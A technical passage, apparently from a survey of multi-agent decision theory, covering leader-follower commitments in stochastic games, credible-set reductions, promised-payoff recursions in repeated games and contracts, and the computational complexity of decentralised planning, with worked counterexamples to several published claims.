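The leader can do better still by randomising. Suppose it continues at its first turn and takes with probability x at its second. If the follower stays in the game, it gets x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 3x on average, and the leader gets 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x. The follower can get 2 by leaving early, so it stays as long as x is at most 2/3. At x = 2/3 the leader earns about 2.67, the value that Dibangoye and colleagues report for four stages.

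### Why the current state may not be enough

The leader's best commitment in the centipede game depends only on the current state, because players can reach each state in only one way, so remembering the past adds no information. In other games, the leader needs to remember past play.

Vorobeychik and Singh originally published a theorem that contradicted this, stating that every discounted leader-follower game has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which both players act only on the current state. They withdrew it in a corrected version of the paper after Vincent Conitzer found a counterexample. Their proof used backward induction and assumed that a single policy is best for the leader from every state.

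In a version of the counterexample with illustrative numbers, the follower moves first and can either do nothing or gain 1 while making the leader lose 1,000. At the second stage, the leader can either do nothing or penalize the follower by 1,000 without affecting its own payoff. The second state is the same whatever the follower did. A leader who acts only on the state must therefore treat both cases alike, so the follower takes the 1 and the leader loses 1,000. A leader who remembers the follower's action can threaten to impose the penalty only if the follower takes the 1. The follower then does nothing, and both players get 0. Raising the 1,000 makes the leader's loss from forgetting arbitrarily large.

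This leader needs to know the follower's action. In the model of Dibangoye and colleagues, the leader can't see the action directly, so the state has to reveal it. Suppose the second state shows what the follower did, and the leader decides on the fine at a third state that is the same whichever action the follower took. A leader who remembers the second state can then make the same threat.

Memory is unnecessary in zero-sum and common-payoff games. In a zero-sum game, the best commitment is an ordinary minimax strategy, which Shapley's recursion computes state by state. In a common-payoff game, Vorobeychik and Singh merge the two players into one decision maker. The resulting Markov decision process has an optimal policy that depends only on the state. Each player carries out its part of this joint policy, and neither can gain by deviating because the policy is already the best for both.

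The zero-sum exception requires both players to discount the future equally. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which every payment passes from one player to the other but the leader is more patient. In one example, play can reach a state by two routes. On one route the follower has no choice, so the leader can always take its best action in that state. On the other route the follower decides whether to enter the state, and the leader has to forgo that action with probability 1/4 to make entering worthwhile. With discount factors of 0.9 for the leader and 2/3 for the follower, the leader earns about 6.33. If it had to use the same probability on both routes, it could earn only about 5.32.

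Researchers often restrict the leader to policies that depend only on the current state anyway, as *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) does. Vorobeychik and Singh point out that with an infinite horizon, a policy that depends on the whole history may not have a finite description.

### From one occupancy state to a set of them

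Dibangoye and colleagues keep history-dependent policies and change the state instead. They first cut the game off after ℓ stages. As in the previous section, an occupancy state ξ determines the average reward each player has accumulated so far, written g_L(ξ) for the leader and g_F(ξ) for the follower.

Cunha and colleagues had earlier analysed leader-follower games using a single occupancy state as the planner's state. Such a state describes only one possible past for the follower. In the centipede game, for example, it can show that play has reached the leader's second turn, but it omits the follower's earlier option to leave with 2. A planner who looks only at what follows that turn would choose to take.

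The credible set keeps that option in view. If c is the credible set at some stage, it contains every occupancy state that the leader's past rules could have produced with some follower behaviour. When the leader chooses a new rule d, the next set is

T(c, d) is the set of all occupancy states that can follow from a member of c when the leader uses d and the follower uses any deterministic rule.

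The name suggests that the set contains only sensible follower behaviour, but it includes foolish behaviour too. The follower's preferences enter only at the end, through the terminal reward:

R(c) = the largest g_L(ξ) among the members ξ of c that maximise g_F(ξ).

All earlier rewards are 0. Before the last stage, the leader's policy is incomplete, and the follower's best response to it may still change.

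The result is a Markov decision process with deterministic transitions. Its states are credible sets, and its actions are the leader's decision rules. Bellman's equation is

V_t(c) = max over d of V_{t+1}(T(c, d)), with V_ℓ(c) = R(c).

### The centipede game as a credible process

The process starts with a set containing one occupancy state, in which the leader is about to move and neither player has earned anything. If the leader takes, the game ends with payoffs (1, 0), where the leader's payoff is listed first. If the leader continues, the set still contains one occupancy state, but now the follower is about to move.

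After the follower's turn, the set has two members. In the first, the follower took and the game ended with (0, 2). In the second, play has reached the leader's second turn with nothing earned. The leader's next rule changes only the second member, but the first stays in the set, and the follower still considers it when comparing outcomes.

The table below shows four leader policies played to the end. It omits follower responses that pass up the last chance to take, since the follower never does better by waiting.

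| Leader's policy | Outcomes in the final set | Outcome the follower prefers | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take at once | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Continue, then take | (0, 2) and (3, 1) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Continue at both turns | (0, 2) and (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 2 |
| Continue, then take with probability 2/3 | (0, 2) and (2.67, 2) | Tie, broken in the leader's favour | 2.67 |

The set with two members is therefore worth 2.67, the most that any rule for the leader's second turn can achieve from there. This is more than the 1 the leader gets by taking at once, so by Bellman's equation the leader should continue at the start. Backward induction went wrong at the second turn because it compared 3 with 2 and ignored the outcome (0, 2).

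### Why the reduction is lossless

Theorem 3.1 of Dibangoye and colleagues states that the credible process is a lossless reduction of the game, meaning that it passes the three tests described earlier. The proof is short for credible sets as defined so far.

A policy in the process is a list of leader rules, and the leader can use the same list in the game. After the last stage, the credible set has one member for each distinct result of a follower policy φ against the leader's policy π. The accumulated rewards of that member are v_L(π, φ) and v_F(π, φ). Choosing the members with the largest g_F therefore selects the results of the policies in BR(π), and the terminal reward becomes

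R(c) = max over φ in BR(π) of v_L(π, φ).

This is what the leader maximises in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, so each leader policy has the same value in both problems. Every optimal policy in the process also corresponds to at least one equilibrium of the game. Several equilibria may share a leader policy and differ only in which of the follower's equally good responses they include. The leader can always carry out its policy because the policy's rules depend only on the leader's own history.

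The same formula covers the zero-sum and common-payoff games in earlier sections. In a zero-sum game, maximising g_F means minimising g_L, so the terminal reward is the leader's worst outcome, and the process becomes the recursion over occupancy sets that Escudie and colleagues use. In a common-payoff game, the follower picks the outcome that is best for both players, so the process solves the team's problem.

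Like an occupancy set, a credible set is determined by the leader's past rules and is little more than a restatement of them. The reduction expresses a game with two objectives through Bellman's equation, but without further simplification, almost no two sequences of past rules lead to the same state.

### Small changes that flip the follower's choice

If nearby credible sets had similar values, a planner could compute values for a sample of them and estimate the rest. Dibangoye and colleagues measure the distance between two sets by finding how far each member of either set is from the closest member of the other, then taking the largest of these gaps. They claim in Theorem 4.3 that the leader's optimal value is uniformly continuous in this distance.

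The centipede game is a counterexample. If the leader takes with probability 2/3 at its second turn, the follower is indifferent and stays, so the leader earns 2.67. If that probability rises to 0.67, the follower's payoff from staying falls to 1.99, so it leaves with 2 and the leader earns 0. The leader has no moves after its second turn, so it can't recover the loss. The two credible sets are nearly identical, but their values differ by 2.67.

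The error is in a supporting lemma, which assumes that when two credible sets are close, the follower's favorite outcomes in each are also close. At a probability of 2/3, two outcomes tie as the follower's best, but at 0.67 only one is best. The follower's best payoff changes smoothly, but the leader's payoff depends on which outcome the follower picks.

Bahmani and colleagues describe a similar jump in a game with unequal discounting. The leader earns about 6.6 by randomising with probability 10/19, which makes the follower indifferent between moving on and staying put. A slight change in that probability can make the follower stay put, leaving the leader with nothing.

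The leader has a best policy here only because of the convention that an indifferent follower chooses in the leader's favor. If the follower chose against the leader, taking with probability 2/3 would earn the leader 0, and for any probability below 2/3, a higher one still below 2/3 would earn more.

These jumps undermine two approximations. Dibangoye and colleagues use point-based value iteration, which computes values at sampled credible sets and relies on the nearest sample elsewhere. Their bound on the leader's loss shrinks to zero as the samples become denser, but the proof depends on continuity. The other approximation is the cutoff after ℓ stages. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, 44 stages give the total reward of any fixed pair of policies to within 0.1. But a small change in the follower's total can change its best response, which may change the leader's payoff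 by much more than 0.1.

A leader can avoid depending on how the follower breaks ties by giving it a strict reason to cooperate. In the centipede game, if the leader takes with probability 0.65, the follower gets 2.05 by staying and the leader gets 2.65, about 0.02 less than if the follower broke a tie in the leader's favor. Ties don't matter to the leader in zero-sum and common-payoff games, because the follower's best payoff determines the leader's.

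### Dropping outcomes that seem redundant

The number of occupancy states in a credible set grows quickly because each follower rule can add new ones. Dibangoye and colleagues reduce it with a filter that groups occupancy states giving the same belief about the current state. Within each group, the filter drops an occupancy state if another has accumulated rewards that are at least as high for both players and strictly higher for one player. If several have identical accumulated rewards, it keeps only one.

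The filter is sound if the leader's rules depend only on the current state. The follower then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so what it can still earn depends only on the belief about the state, as does what the leader will earn from the follower's best response. Future earnings are therefore the same after any two histories that give the same belief. If both players have earned less in one of those histories, they can't end up with more in total than they would after the other.

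If the leader's rules depend on its history, two histories that produce the same belief can still lead to different expected future payoffs. Suppose the follower first chooses left or right. Left earns each player 1, and right earns them nothing. The second state reveals the choice, and the third state is the same in both cases. At the third state, the leader can raise the follower's payoff by 10 by reducing its own by 5.

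When play reaches the third state, the filter sees two pasts with the same belief and accumulated rewards of (1, 1) and (0, 0). It drops the second past, in which the follower chose right. The leader's rule for the bonus can still distinguish between them:

| When the leader pays the bonus | Follower's best choice in the game | Leader's payoff in the game | Leader's payoff after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
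| Never | Left | 1 | 1 |
| Always | Left | −4 | −4 |
| Only if the follower chose right | Right | −5 | 1 |

The rule in the last row is optimal in the filtered process, but a leader who committed to it in the game would lose 5. No policy in the filtered process has a value of −5, so the process doesn't preserve every policy's value. It also has an optimal policy that belongs to no equilibrium of the game.

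Dibangoye and colleagues introduce the filter for policies that depend only on the state, and their proof in Appendix D (Theorem D.6) covers only those policies. But Theorem 3.1 is about the credible process, which they formally define with filtering at every stage and with history-dependent rules allowed. The bonus example shows that the theorem is false in this form. It holds for unfiltered sets with any leader policy, and for filtered sets if the leader in both problems is limited to state-only policies.

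The proof of Theorem 3.1 does not expose the problem because it applies the filter only once, to the final set. Filtering there is harmless for any policy, because no later rule can treat the remaining outcomes differently. In their experiments, Dibangoye and colleagues mention filtering only for the version of the algorithm that uses state-only policies.

### Why finding the best commitment is hard

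The problem remains hard even when the leader is limited to simple policies. Theorem 4.1 of Dibangoye and colleagues shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether some deterministic policy that depends only on the state can earn the leader at least a given amount. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every game.

The proof starts with the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. In a network with three points, for example, a traveller earns 1 for leaving one point, 4 for leaving another and 16 for leaving the third. In three moves, the traveller can earn exactly 21 only by leaving each point once. Deciding whether a traveller can earn an exact total is therefore as hard as finding the route.

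Dibangoye and colleagues then turn this into a game in which the follower first accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the leader gets 20 and the follower gets 0. If it accepts, the leader travels through the network alone and keeps the rewards, and the follower gets 21 minus the leader's total. The follower accepts only if the leader's total is at most 21, so the leader can earn 21 only if a route through all three points exists.

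The follower makes only one decision in this game, so the problem is hard even when the follower's response is simple. But the construction relies on the leader being unable to randomise, because a leader who could might reach an average of 21 by mixing routes that earn more with routes that earn less. Linear programming can solve such averaged problems efficiently, so the theorem doesn't show that finding the best randomised policy is hard.

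Bahmani and colleagues prove a hardness result that covers general strategies in their games with unequal discounting. In their version, the leader proposes a strategy for each player, and the follower accepts or rejects the proposal before play begins. Finding the best proposal is NP-complete if the strategies have no memory and remains NP-hard if they can use the whole history.

### What memory gained in experiments

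Dibangoye and colleagues tested six methods on five small games, with a limit of ten minutes per run. Two apply point-based value iteration to credible sets, one with history-dependent leader policies and the other with state-only policies. Two others use backward induction, one with the follower's long-run value and the other with a "myopic" follower who considers only the immediate reward. The last two list every deterministic policy of both players and solve the resulting one-shot game.

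The games are:

- a centipede game that gets longer with the horizon
- Match, which is based on Conitzer's counterexample and uses states that record the follower's past action
- a version of the tiger problem in which both players can see the tiger
- a broadcast game, in which the players earn 1 if exactly one of them transmits
- a zero-sum patrolling game.

With six stages, the leader's reported value and the running time in seconds were:

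| Game | History-dependent | State-only | Backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4.67 (3.68 s) | 4.67 (0.11 s) | 1 (0.17 s) |
| Match | 0 (0.03 s) | −2,000 (0.03 s) | −2,000 (0.03 s) |
| Tiger | 120 (0.45 s) | 120 (0.30 s) | 120 (0.20 s) |
| Broadcast | 5.93 (208.6 s) | 5.93 (0.59 s) | 5.93 (0.09 s) |
| Patrolling | 0 (66.23 s) | 0 (4.0 s) | 0 (0.14 s) |

Myopic backward induction earned the same payoff as the full version in all five games. The two methods that list every policy did not get beyond two stages. In the centipede game, each player has 32 deterministic policies with two stages and about 9 × 10²¹ with three.

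Match is the only game in the table where memory helps. In the centipede game, planning over credible sets raises the leader's value from 1 to 4.67, but a state-only policy can achieve this value. If the payoffs keep rising by 2 per round, the calculation from the four-stage game accounts for the increase, since the leader continues until its last turn and then takes with probability 2/3, which earns 4 + 2/3.

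In the team and zero-sum games, backward induction already finds the right value, so using history-dependent policies only adds computing time. Solving Patrolling takes 66 seconds with history-dependent policies and 0.14 seconds with backward induction, and both give a value of 0. It therefore makes sense to check how the players' rewards are related before choosing a method.

Some of the values reported for longer centipede games are too high to be achievable. Dibangoye and colleagues report 7 for history-dependent policies and 6.67 for state-only ones with eight stages, and 9 and 8.67 with ten. Memory can't explain the gap, because each state in this game has only one possible history. If the payoffs follow the same pattern, the best possible values are 6.67 and 8.67. A value of 7 would require the leader to take with certainty at its last turn, but the follower would then end the game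 one turn earlier.

Dibangoye and colleagues found a similar error in patrolling. When the history-dependent method sampled additional credible sets, it relied on mistakes in the computed follower responses and overestimated the leader's value. Anyone using such a policy can check its value by holding the policy fixed and solving the follower's problem exactly. Only the follower then has choices to make, so this is an ordinary planning problem, and its solution gives the leader's true payoff.

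## Can accumulated or promised payoffs stand in for the history?

A leader who threatens a follower with a penalty has to remember whether the follower has incurred it. The leader could remember the full history, but a few numbers are often enough. Some methods add the payoffs earned so far to the state, as the planner does with credible sets. Others add the payoffs that each player can still expect.

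### Payoffs earned so far

Even a single decision maker who sees the state may need to remember its rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has two objectives and each reward has one entry per objective. The agent's first step earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. Both outcomes lead to the same state, where the agent chooses (4, 0) or (0, 4) as its second reward. It wants a balanced result, so its utility is the smaller of its two totals.

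An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the opposite one and always ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that looks only at the state guesses wrong half the time and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2 whatever probabilities it uses to choose.

Bellman's equation fails here because utilities don't add up. The smaller entry of (4, 0) is 0, and so is the smaller entry of (0, 4), but the smaller entry of their sum is 4. As *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, any nonlinear utility can cause this problem. The remedy is an augmented state (s, g), where g is the list of discounted rewards so far:

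Vₜ(s, g) = max over a of E[ Vₜ₊₁(s′, g + γᵗr) ], with V_T(s, g) = u(g).

Here r is the new list of rewards and u is the utility function. The agent receives no payoff until the end, when u turns the totals into a single number. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the state must also include the time step. With discounting, a reward adds less to the totals the later it arrives.

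Some problems don't need the extra entries. If u is a weighted sum, past rewards add the same amount to every option and can't change the choice. In a deterministic environment, a fixed plan without randomisation always reaches each stage with the same totals, so recording the totals adds no information.

Whether an agent needs memory also depends on what it averages. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a patient, who undergoes a treatment once, with a company that processes many videos a day. The patient cares about the average utility of an outcome, and the company about the utility of the average outcome. In the example above, an agent with the company's goal needs no memory. It can toss a coin at the second step, which gives average totals of (4, 4) and a utility of 4. But in other problems, the company's goal can also require memory.

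Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may involve several timescales. Workers who handle toxic substances can be harmed by a large dose in one day, a large total over a month or a high average over years. A scheduler can penalise each day's dose separately without enlarging the state, but limiting monthly totals requires tracking a running total for each worker.

The agent can use an augmented state only if it can observe its rewards. Vamplew and Foale note that a robot may have special sensors that measure rewards during training but not afterwards. They extend their example with a safe route that always earns (3, 3). If the agent can see the first reward on the original route, that route is worth 4 and the safe one is worth 3. If the agent knows only the average first reward of (2, 2) from a learned model, the original route is worth 2, and the agent should take the safe one. A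 designer who knows that rewards will be hidden later should leave observed rewards out of the agent's state during training. This is the information compatibility requirement applied to a single player.

The running total, when available, can take far fewer values than the history. Suppose two objectives each earn a whole number from 0 to 4 at each of ten steps, without discounting. There are about 95 trillion possible reward sequences but only 41 × 41 = 1,681 totals. Each additional objective multiplies the number of totals by 41, and discounting makes sequences less likely to share a total. Large problems can remain hard, and *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes exact optimisation of Nash social welfare, a fairness measure based on the product of the objectives' returns, as intractable.

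### Payoffs still owed

In *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, Spear and Srivastava (1987) studied a principal who hires an agent repeatedly and can base later rewards on earlier results. They showed that the agent's expected discounted utility from now on can serve as the state, so the principal doesn't need to remember the earlier results that led it to owe this amount.

The leader with the 1,000-point penalty from the previous section can use the same idea. At the first stage, it promises the follower 0 for doing nothing and −1,000 for taking the 1. At the second stage, it needs only the current state and the promise that applies.

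Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016), in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, derive the recursion for an insurance problem. In each period, a person privately learns how much they need to consume, θ, which chance redraws independently every time. The person reports a need, and the planner responds with a basic utility u(θ) today and a promise w(θ) for the future. The person values today's consumption at θu(θ), and it costs the planner C(u(θ)). If the planner owes the person v, its problem is

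K(v) = max over u and w of Σ_θ π(θ) [ −C(u(θ)) + γK(w(θ)) ],

where π(θ) is the probability of θ. The planner faces two constraints:

v = Σ_θ π(θ) [ θu(θ) + γw(θ) ]

θu(θ) + γw(θ) ≥ θu(θ̂) + γw(θ̂) for every true need θ and false report θ̂.

The first constraint makes the planner keep its promise, and the second ensures that no one gains by lying. Suppose the possible needs are 0.5 and 1.5, and reporting the higher one raises u by 2. This increase is worth 1 to a person with low need and 3 to a person with high need. Reporting the higher need must therefore reduce the discounted promise by at least 1, or people with low need would lie, and by at most 3, or people with high need would. Golosov and colleagues prove that the best contract with two possible needs makes people with low need exactly indifferent, so the reduction here is 1.

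Golosov and colleagues impose conditions on how promised payoffs grow over time, so that a planner with an infinite horizon cannot appear to keep its promises by postponing them forever. These conditions hold automatically if utility is bounded.

### Promises that players want to keep

Unlike the planner in the insurance problem, players in an ordinary repeated game can't commit to a contract. They can therefore promise one another only payoffs that some equilibrium of the remaining game would deliver, but those are the payoffs the analyst is trying to find.

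Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, solved this problem by applying the recursion to whole sets of payoffs. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, presents their method for games in which the players' actions a produce a public outcome y with probability P(y | a). Let gᵢ(a) be player i's expected payoff in one round, and measure total payoffs as a discounted average per round. Given a set W of possible promises, the operator B produces a new set B(W). A list of payoffs v, one per player, belongs to B(W) if there are actions a and a promise w(y) in W for every outcome y such that, for each player i,

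vᵢ = (1 − γ) gᵢ(a) + γ Σ_y P(y | a) wᵢ(y)

vᵢ ≥ (1 − γ) gᵢ(a′) + γ Σ_y P(y | a′) wᵢ(y),

where a′ is any list of actions that differs from a only in player i's action. The first condition says that today's payoff and the promises add up to v. The second says that no player gains by deviating today. Players may also randomise.

A set W is self-generating if B(W) contains W. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff. To obtain a payoff v in W, the players choose the actions that support it, observe y and move on to w(y). Since w(y) is also in W, it too has supporting actions and promised payoffs, so the players can continue this way forever. The set of all equilibrium payoffs is the largest self-generating set and the largest fixed point of B.

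For example, suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The players see each other's actions after every round. Let W contain only (3, 3) and (1, 1).

The players can obtain (1, 1) by defecting and promising (1, 1) whatever happens, because a player who cooperates alone loses 1 today and gains nothing later. To obtain (3, 3), they cooperate and promise (3, 3) if both do so and (1, 1) otherwise. A defector then gets 4 today and 1 in every later round, so cooperation requires

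3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + γ, or γ ≥ 1/3.

If γ is at least 1/3, W is self-generating and cooperation in every round is an equilibrium outcome. If γ is lower, no threat can sustain cooperation in every round, because a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting, so (1, 1) is the harshest possible punishment.

An analyst who doesn't know which set to test can start with a very large one and apply B repeatedly. If we consider only strategies in which both players always take the same action, and let them use a shared coin toss to choose between promises, each set is a range. Defecting on a cooperator gains 1 today, so cooperation is possible only if the gap between the best and worst promises is at least (1 − γ)/γ. The required gap is 1 when γ = 0.5 and 4 when γ = 0.2.

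| Applications of B | Range when γ = 0.5 | Range when γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.75 to 3.25 | 0.96 to 1.44 |
| Limit | 1 to 3 | 1 |

When γ = 0.2, the first step still allows cooperation because it uses the impossible promises 0 and 4. Once those promises are removed, the remaining gap is too small to support cooperation.

Unlike value iteration, B doesn't shrink the error at every step, so the starting set matters. If the analyst starts with only (1, 1), the set never grows, even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Starting with a very large set works because a larger set of promises supports at least as many payoffs.

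### Who can keep track of the promise?

All the players must know which promise applies, but they don't have to see each other's actions as long as they all see the outcome that determines the promise. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma see only a public signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.3 if one defects. They cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever. With γ = 0.5, this is worth about 2.82 to each player, compared with 2.77 for defecting immediately. The noise lowers their payoffs because a bad signal eventually ends cooperation even if nobody has defected. It also raises the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation from 1/3 to about 0.48.

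Now suppose each player sees a separate private signal with the same probabilities. A player who sees a bad signal and believes the other has followed the strategy will conclude that the signal was noise. The other player probably saw a good signal and plans to cooperate, so the first may do better to ignore the bad one. But if players ignore bad signals, nothing deters defection. The players also no longer share a promise, since one may think cooperation has ended while the other expects it to continue. Each would need beliefs about what the other has seen, so the recursion over a shared promise no longer works.

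Levin restricts attention to strategies that depend only on public information. As with strategies based on the public belief, the equilibria found this way are still equilibria of the full game, but the operator may miss equilibria in which players use their private information.

A single promised payoff may not be enough when private information persists from one period to the next. *A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence* (Phelan and Fernandes, 1999) explains that it is enough only if everyone knows how the agent ranks future contracts. Suppose one contract promises 2 to an agent whose type is low next period and 6 to one whose type is high, while another promises 4 to both. If next period's type is equally likely to be low or high, whatever it is today, both contracts are worth 4. If the type stays the same with probability 0.9, the first contract is worth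 2.4 to an agent who is low today and 5.6 to one who is high, while the second is still worth 4 to both. The planner therefore can't tell from the number 4 what an agent would gain by lying about its type.

Phelan and Fernandes's solution is to track what the agent would get after lying as well as after telling the truth. Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025), in *Insurance and Inequality with Persistent Private Information*, use an equivalent list with one promised payoff for each type the agent might now have. The planner also remembers the last report, which determines the probabilities of those types.

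Some lists are impossible to deliver. In Bloedel and colleagues' model, an agent privately learns its income and can understate it but not overstate it. If there are two income levels that tend to persist, the promise to the high-income type must be larger, since that type can always claim the low income and keep the difference. Any list that satisfies this condition is possible. As in the repeated game, the possible lists form the largest self-generating set.

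*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (October 2026) states a similar requirement for public summaries in general: two public histories can share a summary only if they lead to the same current conditions, expectations, available choices and future rules for every private type the agent might have.

In a partially observable stochastic game, a player's type can include its whole private history. In the earlier four-stage example, the planner might therefore need eight promises per player by the last stage, and the number would double with each further stage unless some histories were equivalent.

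### Algorithms for stochastic games

In a stochastic game, the operator works with one set of promises for each state. Gan and Majumdar (2025) use it in *Value-Set Iteration* to find correlated equilibria, in which a principal privately recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying. They credit Murray and Gordon with an early version of the algorithm in 2007. MacDermed and Isbell added approximations in 2009 so that it would finish in finite time, but Gan and Majumdar say that this work and a 2011 extension lacked a formal analysis of the key claims.

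Gan and Majumdar assume that everyone sees the state, and that all recommendations and actions become public after each stage. Their algorithm starts with sets containing every conceivable promise and shrinks them, rounding them to a grid as it goes. It returns a policy that earns the principal at most ε less than the best exact equilibrium, though an agent may be able to gain up to δ by disobeying. For n agents, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in (1/(εδ(1 − γ)))ⁿ⁺¹.

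This bound grows quickly with the number of agents. If the principal's possible values span a range of 1, and ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the number of iterations is about 1.06 million per state for two agents and 108 million for three. Gan and Majumdar also give an algorithm for games in which only a few players act in each state. It can drop players who have been inactive for long enough, so its running time is polynomial in the number of agents. But with the same ε, δ and γ, it has to store the last 57 states. The time bound then includes the number of states raised to the power 58, or 10⁵⁸ for a game with ten states.

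The allowance δ is meant for cases like one of Gan and Majumdar's games, where the principal gets its best possible value only if a promise exactly matches an irrational number. Any policy that uses only rational probabilities gives the principal the worst possible value.

Policies that use the history are easier to compute than policies that depend only on the current state. Gan and Majumdar prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a near-optimal state-only equilibrium, even with two agents and three stages. A state-only policy ties together decisions that promises let the principal make separately.

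Cutting the game off early is also risky. If the players in the prisoner's dilemma know which round is last, backward induction rules out cooperation from the start, no matter how many rounds there are, as in the centipede game. Gan and Majumdar's algorithm also stops after finitely many steps, but it avoids this problem by starting with promises that are too generous instead of assuming that nothing follows the last step.

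*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal and a single agent who each make private observations over a finite number of stages. The principal commits to a policy, the agent reports what it has seen, and the principal recommends an action. Gan and colleagues assume that the state and everything that happened become public at the end of each stage, so private information does not last long enough to require a separate promise for each type.

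The algorithm works backwards to compute a set of payoff pairs, with one payoff for each player, for every combination of previous state and actions. The principal then builds the policy forwards, starting with the pair that is best for itself. At each stage it solves a linear program to find the current rule and the next promises, then picks the promise that matches what happens. The principal therefore does not have to write down a policy for every history. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game, the number of stages and 1/ε, and the agent never gains by lying or disobeying.

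Without the assumption about what becomes public, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and so believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. This is true even if the principal sees everything and only the agent lacks information.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the principal can learn them over T repetitions of the game. Each player's total loss from imperfect play then grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the bound on the average loss is ten times smaller with a million repetitions than with 1,000. The agent may be able to gain by deviating while the principal is learning.

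### What each kind of payoff preserves

Accumulated payoffs are determined by past play, whereas promised payoffs are part of the solution. Two plays of a game can reach the same state with the same accumulated payoffs and continue differently because the players have made different promises.

| | Payoffs so far | Promised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| What they preserve | The best expected utility of a single decision maker | The payoffs of equilibria in public strategies, or the value of the best commitment |
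| Entries added to the state | One per objective, and the time step | One per player, or one per type if private information persists |
| What players must observe | Their rewards | The outcomes that determine the next promise |

Replacing the history with promises preserves the payoffs but not every strategy that produces them. In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.5, players can sustain (3, 3) by punishing a defection with either permanent defection or two rounds of defection. Both are equilibria with the same payoffs, so a solver looking for promises that support (3, 3) needs to find only one.

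Counting entries also understates the work, because each promise can take any value within a range. A grid with 100 values per entry has 10,000 points for two players with one promise each, and 100 million if each player needs a promise for each of two types. Abreu and colleagues show that the search can sometimes be limited to extreme promises, because the one-round problems have solutions that use only those. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players need only the best promise, 3, and the worst, 1.

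## What does it cost to solve the reduced problem?

With an occupancy state, a planner can use Bellman's equation, but each step of the recursion searches over decision rules instead of actions. Practical algorithms have to find good rules without listing them all, because after a few stages there are too many.

### Counting rules

Garrido-Merchán counts the rules for a player with four possible private observations and three actions. A rule assigns an action to each observation, so the player has 3⁴ = 81 rules, and two such players have 81² = 6,561 pairs of rules. Three players with eight observations and four actions each have about 280 trillion combinations of rules for a single step.

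In Recycling robots, a standard test problem, two robots collect cans and have to recharge their batteries. Each robot has three actions and two possible observations per stage, and the hidden state has four values. The problem reaches 6,561 pairs at its third stage.

| Stage | Observation sequences per robot | Deterministic rules per robot | Pairs of rules | Entries in the occupancy state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
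| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 81 | 144 |
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 6,561 | 5,184 |
| 4 | 8 | 6,561 | 43 million | 186,624 |
| 5 | 16 | 43 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 6.7 million |
| 10 | 512 | about 10²⁴⁴ | about 10⁴⁸⁸ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of observation sequences, which doubles at every stage. The occupancy state grows more slowly. Its number of entries increases by a factor of 36 per stage, because each of the two robots adds one of three actions and one of two observations to its history. If both robots have followed deterministic rules, most entries are zero, but about a million can be positive at stage ten.

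A randomised rule for four observation sequences and three actions consists of twelve probabilities. In a zero-sum game, the minimax theorem lets a linear program find the best probabilities without considering the 81 deterministic rules one by one. A linear program doesn't work for a team, because the planner has to choose both players' rules at once and the expected reward contains products of their probabilities.

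### What an exact reduction cannot remove

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. NEXP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

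| Problem with a finite horizon | Complexity, as listed by Garrido-Merchán |
|---|---|
| Markov decision process | P-complete |
| Zero-sum game with a visible state | In P |
| Single decision maker with a hidden state | PSPACE-complete |
| Team with private observations (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete |

The result for teams assumes a horizon shorter than the number of states. A proposed solution is a joint policy, which can take exponential space to write down because it specifies an action for every history. Some problems in NEXP provably can't be solved in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP, even if P = NP.

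If a polynomial-time procedure could convert every Dec-POMDP into an equivalent single-agent problem of polynomial size and with a similarly short horizon, a polynomial amount of memory would be enough to solve both. Garrido-Merchán points out that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP would then be the same class, which would be a great surprise. The coordinator described earlier does turn a team's problem into an exactly equivalent single-agent one, but its actions are decision rules. There can be exponentially many of these, so the new problem can be exponentially larger.

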